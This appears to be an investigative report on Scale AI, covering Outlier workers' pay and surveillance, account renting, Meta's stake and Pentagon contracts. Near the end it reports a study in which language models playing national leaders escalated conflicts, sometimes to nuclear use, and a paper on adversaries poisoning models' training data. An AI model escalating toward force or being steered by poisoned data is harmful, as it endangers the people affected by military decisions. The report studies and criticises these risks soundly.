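AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, was about to begin a doctorate in literature in Britain when he joined Outlier at $15 an hour, slightly above the minimum wage. Over three months he spent about 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training. Even at the full rate for every paid hour, that comes to $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated that, counting all unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

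A timer accounts for some of the gap. When a task runs over its limit, workers can abandon it or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they don't finish within the extra time. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document, could not find the last error the system had flagged, and risked not being paid for the task. A worker in India earned between $20 and $30 before Outlier suspended the account for a policy breach and paid none of the money.

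The supply of tasks is also unreliable. A language worker in Portugal gets emails at one in the morning about new work, which is gone by breakfast because others stay up to claim it. Outlier's terms don't guarantee a minimum amount of work.

These interviews are not a random sample, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, workers in different countries described the same unpaid training and timers, and their accounts match McKinney's complaint. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about pay. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Those totals can't confirm or refute the workers' estimates without the number of hours worked.

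Some workers value the flexibility. One contractor told AlgorithmWatch that they chose when, how and for how long they worked. The job attracts single parents and people who look after elderly relatives, because they can fit tasks around their care work. The advertised rates of up to $40 an hour suggest that experts can also earn more than general labelers. Mira Wallis, a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, recalled a woman who listed the difficulties of platform work but said that she was ultimately free. Wallis calls platform work "the best of bad alternatives" for some people, so someone might need the job and still resent its terms.

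The work itself can trouble people more than the pay. Down (2026) interviewed ten Outlier workers in Britain, the United States and Australia for the Guardian article *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. Outlier advertises for experts in fields such as medicine and physics, but seven of the ten described searching strangers' Instagram and Facebook accounts and tagging people's names, locations and friends. Some of the accounts belonged to children. The assignments required material that nobody had submitted before, so workers had to keep finding new people. One worker tried to use photos of celebrities instead. Others collected copyrighted artwork or transcribed the soundtracks of pornography, although one student said they had been promised a project without nudity.

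A source at Scale told the Guardian that workers viewed only public accounts and did not log in to their own accounts to view them. The source said Scale used children's public social media data but did not ask for copyrighted art or accept projects involving pornography. The source also said workers could stop a task that made them uncomfortable, and that Scale shut tasks down when someone flagged inappropriate content. The source was not aware of any task that involved labeling people's ages, but Down saw a task in which workers had to arrange photos from a person's Facebook account by age, and the documents support the workers on this point.

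The workers also complained that they had to pass unpaid interviews with an AI system to qualify for some projects, and that their pay fell after they joined. According to the source, pay changes only if a worker opts in to a lower-paid project. Most of the ten were still accepting assignments. A Scale spokesperson said the company regularly hears from skilled contributors who value the flexibility.

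### The trade in accounts

Outlier sets its pay by country, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Brokers sell such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp, and some account holders let another person do the work for a share of the earnings. The workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary home connection in the right country. These are harder to detect than commercial virtual private networks, whose addresses are widely known.

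AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how its reporters tested this market under false names. One reporter, posing as a resident of Spain named "Bartolome", let a man with a Kenyan phone number start an Outlier application using a Spanish number and proxy. The reporter stopped after Outlier sent a confirmation message and asked for photo identification. "Bartolome" also tried to buy an account for $70. The seller took the money, asked for another $30 and then $50 more, and never delivered the account.

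The reporters then posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who offered 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. Six people from Kenya got in touch. One said he had worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half, and another sent images of work done on an Italian account. So many Kenyans may have replied because Remotasks had closed there, which left many experienced workers without legal access to Scale's projects.

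The investigation shows that people advertise and look for these accounts, but it is less clear how often the trade succeeds. The first test ended before the identity check, and the attempted purchase turned out to be a scam. AlgorithmWatch's other evidence consists of statements and screenshots from brokers and workers. One team leader complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the company catches many of them. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

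### The privacy complaints

Those defenses, and Outlier's broader collection of data about its workers, are now before European regulators. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. A company normally deals with the regulator in the EU country where it has its main European establishment, which acts as the lead authority. Scale has no such establishment, so the workers complained where they live and work, and the regulators could reach different conclusions.

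The complaints rest partly on a technical report by DiPLab, a Paris research group that studies platform labor. Up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to the complaints as described in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and noyb alleges that these send out workers' IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages they are viewing.

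Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification firm. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Scale repeats them without explaining why. The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, and noyb also says four of the workers asked Scale for theirs and got no answer.

Scale rejected the allegations on October 28. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale said that Outlier discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay. Scale also said that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves, and that the company neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models.

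The trade in accounts lends some support to the argument about fraud. A verified owner could pass an identity check at sign-up and then hand the account to somebody else, so there is a case for repeating the check. But fraud prevention does not obviously explain why a work platform should send data to TikTok or LinkedIn. Outlier's March 2026 privacy policy describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

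Scale's argument that workers agreed is also weaker than it sounds. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing means losing paid work. Outlier's notice on screen monitoring, dated August 2026, relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. Under that legal basis, a company weighs its needs against people's rights. On monitored projects the tool captures the screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Workers may refuse, but then they can't start or continue a paid session on that project. An automated detection can lead Scale to withhold payment or suspend an account, in severe cases after a single capture.

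According to the notice, the tool also can't record keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. This does not contradict DiPLab's finding, because the trackers are separate software. Regulators still need to confirm the finding, and as of early November 2026, none had ruled on the complaints. The total of 900,000 freelancers does not show how many people the trackers followed.

### Does pressure on workers make the data worse?

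McKinney also alleges in his lawsuit that workers had too little time to write safety data, such as suitable answers to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). If that is right, the time limits affected the product Scale sells, including the examples that teach a model how to respond to someone in danger.

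The pay rules that workers describe reward haste. If a task pays $25 for the first hour and $10 an hour after that, someone who takes 90 minutes to check everything earns $30, or $20 an hour. A worker who submits a rough answer just before the first hour ends earns $25 an hour and can move on to the next task. On a project that pays nothing for unfinished work, the careful worker also risks losing all of their pay. Reviewers can reject rough answers, but only if they notice the faults, and they may be working against a timer too.

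*The Verge* interviewed more than two dozen annotators, including people who worked for Remotasks, and found many of them jaded by low pay, irregular work and secrecy about its purpose. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of those interviews, concludes that these conditions harm both the workers' lives and the quality of their work. Secrecy plausibly lowers quality because people who don't know what a label is for can't easily judge unclear cases. One person interviewed by the *Guardian* wondered why a project needed pictures of dead animals.

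The effect of rented accounts is less certain. A Kenyan mathematician using an Italian account may solve problems as well as its owner would, but the arrangement would spoil a project that depends on native Italian speakers. Low pay also drives some capable people away. John stopped taking tasks and continued his doctorate.

All of this evidence is indirect, drawn from workers' accounts, a lawsuit that never reached trial and the incentives in the pay rules. Scale has the workforce and records to run a direct test. It could give similar workers the same tasks with different pay rates and time limits, then have experts grade the results without knowing which rate and limit applied to each.

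## Meta's 49 percent stake and Scale's military and corporate contracts

Meta was already a customer of Scale and a minor investor when it bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025. It wanted Wang as well as the data. Meta was behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was assembling a laboratory to build "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses people. Wang left Scale to lead the laboratory as Meta's first chief AI officer. Until then, Meta had largely avoided big investments in startups (Fortune, 2025).

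### The terms of the deal

Meta paid about $14.3 billion for its 49 percent stake, which implies a value of about $29.2 billion for the whole company, more than twice its earlier valuation of $13.8 billion. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Scale said that its employees and investors would share in the proceeds, so Scale itself gained much less than $14.3 billion to spend. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that roughly ten employees followed Wang to Meta.

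Meta's shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to elect Scale's directors, but it has more influence over Scale than this suggests. Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, kept a seat on Scale's board, and Scale AI (2026) called him the board's chairman in a July 2026 announcement. That board chose Scale's current chief executive. Scale also sells data to Meta's rivals, though there is no public evidence that Wang has passed on a rival's secrets.

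The structure also spared Meta a routine antitrust review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company planning a large purchase of voting shares or assets must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days while they review it. Neither buying non-voting shares nor hiring someone requires this notice. The agencies can still challenge a minority purchase if it may substantially lessen competition, but they must open the case on their own initiative.

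Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with the chatbot company Inflection, and Google with Character.AI. Regulators can review such deals. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared it. No regulator appears to have acted against the Scale deal. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta (2026) describes competition cases over Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook Marketplace but none over Scale, though an informal inquiry might not appear there.

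The same report's note on private investments gives only totals and doesn't name Scale, but it does give a rough idea of how Meta values the stake. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $8.2 billion in companies that it accounts for by the equity method, which generally applies when an investor has significant influence, and $20.2 billion in other private companies. Scale is almost certainly in the second group, because the first is too small to include a $14.3 billion stake unless Meta had written off a large part of it.

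Meta records that second group at cost and changes the figure only when a comparable share sale shows a new price or when Meta judges that an investment has lost value. Its write-downs for the whole group came to $624 million, or 4.4 percent of what it paid for Scale, so it had not recorded a large loss on Scale by then. But under these rules, the figure could stay near the purchase price for years without anyone testing what a buyer would pay.

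### Customers leave and rivals gain

Labs give their data vendors unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading rubrics and product plans, according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. After the deal, Meta, a competitor of these labs, owned nearly half of Scale, which held this material. Business Insider found exposed Google Docs files the same month, which probably added to clients' concerns.

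According to Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. That equals 23 percent of Scale's 2024 revenue. OpenAI also confirmed within days that it was phasing out its work with Scale. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that OpenAI had begun to wind down the relationship before the Meta deal because it needed more specialized data.

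Other vendors were already strong in specialized data. Surge AI, founded in 2020 and built without outside investors, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, when Scale had $870 million. Mercor, which started as a recruiting company, finds doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write tasks and rubrics. Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee in September 2025, alleging that the employee took confidential customer documents with him. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion the next month.

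Even Meta kept buying from these rivals. In August 2025 TechCrunch, citing unnamed people, reported that researchers in Wang's new laboratory considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. Meta disputed that there was a quality problem. If the report was right, Scale had lost ground with a customer whose 49 percent stake gave it reason to favor Scale.

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14 percent of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Jason Droege, who had taken over from Wang as interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. The company planned to hire again later that year in the divisions that serve businesses and governments.

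### From training data to applications

In September 2025, Droege said Scale had grown every month since the deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Revenue for the year was just under $1 billion, up almost 15 percent. In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) says the data business had its best results in the second half of the year, after the deal, and is now profitable.

These figures make a collapse unlikely, but they don't show that the departed labs came back. When the deal closed, a Meta spokesperson said the two companies would deepen their work on training data. Larger orders from Meta could have made up for smaller ones from Google and OpenAI, but Scale does not publish its revenue by customer.

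Scale's faster-growing business is applications, which are AI systems it builds for a particular organization. Scale sends its own engineers to work with the customer, fit a model to the customer's documents and procedures, and test it on the tasks its staff do. Clients include the oil company BP, the insurer Allianz, the accounting firm Ernst & Young and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. One healthcare project is meant to get expert advice to doctors whose patients have rare conditions. In Qatar, Scale has built applications for the education ministry, the Council of Ministers and the national museums.

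Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive on August 10, 2026. He had spent much of his career selling technology to large organizations, and Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets his appointment as a sign of Scale's direction. *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (Axios, 2026) reports that, around the same time, Scale forecast that applications would overtake its data business within 18 months. DeSouza described applications as an addition to data labeling and expected demand for both to grow.

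The forecast is ambitious but possible. In September 2025, Droege put revenue from applications at $200 million to $300 million. If it was $250 million for the year, data brought in around $750 million. Scale expects applications revenue to roughly double in 2026, which would bring it to about $500 million. If data sales stay flat, applications would then have to grow another 50 percent in 2027 to match them. If data sales fall, applications could overtake them sooner, so meeting the forecast would not in itself be good news.

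On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps leading labs refine and evaluate their models. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and Scale's confirmation. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in this business and had restructured the team to suit its customers' changing needs. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. OpenAI had said 18 months earlier that it was leaving Scale, so either some of the work continued or the description is out of date.

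### Military work before the deal

Forbes reports that Scale began working for the Pentagon in 2020. In January 2022, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center signed an agreement that let government agencies buy up to $249 million of Scale's services, according to Sacra's *Scale's $249 million DoD Contract*. That figure is a maximum, and actual spending can be far lower.

In May 2023 Scale announced that it had installed Donovan, its software for military and intelligence staff, on a classified network of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Donovan connects language models to a unit's material, such as orders and intelligence reports. An officer can ask where a particular unit was last seen and get an answer drawn from hundreds of reports. The answer includes references so that the officer can check it, because a language model can produce a plausible location that appears in none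 of the reports.

In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, hired Scale to develop tests for language models in military use. People with military expertise were to write questions and reference answers, others were to review them, and the Pentagon was to keep the set out of models' training data. Scale was designing tests for a kind of product it was also selling to the Pentagon, much as it now ranks the models of labs that buy its data.

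In November 2024, Scale introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Llama 3 is a language model that Meta lets others download and adapt. Its license ordinarily forbids military use, but that month Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The two companies were therefore working together on military AI before Meta bought its stake.

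Scale advertised Defense Llama with a sample exchange in which a user asks which bombs would destroy a reinforced concrete building with little damage to its surroundings. The news site The Intercept showed the model's reply to weapons and targeting experts, who called it worthless and said that real planners would not choose a bomb this way. Scale responded that the example only illustrated that a customized model can answer military questions. Although an advertisement is poor evidence of how well a product works, Scale chose this example, and a customer without targeting experience could easily have thought the answer was sound.

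### The $500 million agreement

Scale signed two more deals in 2025, one with the Army for $99 million and a CDAO agreement in September with a ceiling of $100 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised that ceiling to $500 million. The agreement is an "other transaction", a type of contract that is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Any part of the Pentagon can send money to a central office and start its own project with Scale at prices negotiated in advance. It doesn't have to invite other bidders, and the CDAO pays part of the cost, according to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). This saves months of paperwork, but a rival with a better product may never get to compete for a project.

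The agreement covers Donovan, a platform for adapting and testing language models, and the labeling work on which Scale built its business. Donovan runs on the Pentagon's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. At a center in St. Louis, annotators mark objects in infrared and radar images, and some of their labels train systems that help soldiers recognize targets. A wrong label could contribute to an attack on the wrong vehicle, so these labels need more careful checking than rankings of chatbot answers.

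The $500 million reported in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) is a ceiling on the agreement, and Scale may receive less. Scale said demand had exceeded the first ceiling, and Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) notes that this took only eight months. If so, military offices had probably planned projects worth around $100 million or more by then. Neither Scale nor these reports say how much the Pentagon has paid.

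On the day Scale announced the increase, Axios (2026) published an interview in which Droege said that AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, government and the military. This was also a sales pitch, since Scale offers engineers and human experts as the remedy. But an executive has little to gain from exaggerating the faults of a technology his company deploys. Customers had also told Droege about products that usually worked well and then made huge mistakes.

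### Thunderforge: AI in military planning

Such a mistake could be serious in military planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in planning operations. Microsoft supplies language models, and the weapons company Anduril contributes software for modeling and simulation. The first intended users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, whose staffs plan campaigns and divide ships, aircraft and supplies across their regions.

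Suppose planners need to supply an island after its main port has closed. They would give the system the commander's goal, intelligence reports, and data on the available ships, aircraft and fuel. Agents would search this material and draft several courses of action, perhaps an airlift, a landing at a smaller harbor and a mix of the two. A simulation would then test each option against an opponent's likely moves. It might show the airlift is fastest but runs short of fuel on the ninth day. The planners would check the assumptions, revise the drafts and simulate them again, and the commander would then choose a course of action.

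Scale and the Pentagon say that the system works under human oversight, and in this example a person does make the final decision, though the software influences it. If the agents overlook a report of mines near the smaller harbor, the commander will compare three options without knowing that one is far more dangerous than it looks. Staff can catch the error only by reading the underlying reports, and a main reason to use the system is to save the time that takes. Having some planners work without the software and compare their plans with its drafts would be a useful safeguard.

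Little is known about how Thunderforge has performed. In its review of 2025, Scale AI says it still leads the project but does not say how many planners use Thunderforge or whether it has shaped a real operation. Neither Scale nor the Pentagon appears to have published a comparison of plans made with and without it.

### Wang's case for military AI and its critics

Wang has publicly argued for this kind of work for years. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president that began "America must win the AI war." He called for more federal spending on data and computing power, more energy, and faster adoption of AI across the government. His main concern was that China would put the technology to military use first. Much of what he asked for would also have increased demand for Scale's products. He could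 still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it.

Two months later, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper supports a stronger US military and secure supplies of chips and drones, but warns against a race for sole control of superintelligence. If one country seemed close to that goal, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. Each side would expect sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

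The paper is more cautious than the letter. A government that set out to win an AI war might well provoke the sabotage the paper predicts. The two are consistent only if "winning" means staying ahead in useful applications and stopping short of dominance, and a rival may not be able to tell that from a bid for dominance.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the country under attack can be fairly sure it could strike back. Progress in AI is much harder to see. A government would have to guess how far along its rival was, and whether destroying a data center would stop the project or only delay it by a few months. If it guessed wrong, it could start a war over a program that posed no immediate threat.

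Other critics object to any use of language models in military decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 and acted without human supervision, so the results can't be applied directly to Thunderforge, where agents advise military staff. But they give planners a reason to check whether a newer model's suggestions tend towards the use of force.

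*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) recommends keeping commercial models out of military systems. These models learn from huge amounts of public text, which an adversary can seed with misleading material, and they may contain personal data that helps an enemy find or target people. Defense Llama is exposed to part of this risk because anyone can download the Llama model it is built on and search for weaknesses, which further training on military documents doesn't reliably remove. A military that followed the paper's advice would have to build its own models from data it controls, at far greater cost, and Wang would reply that China is unlikely to wait while it does so.
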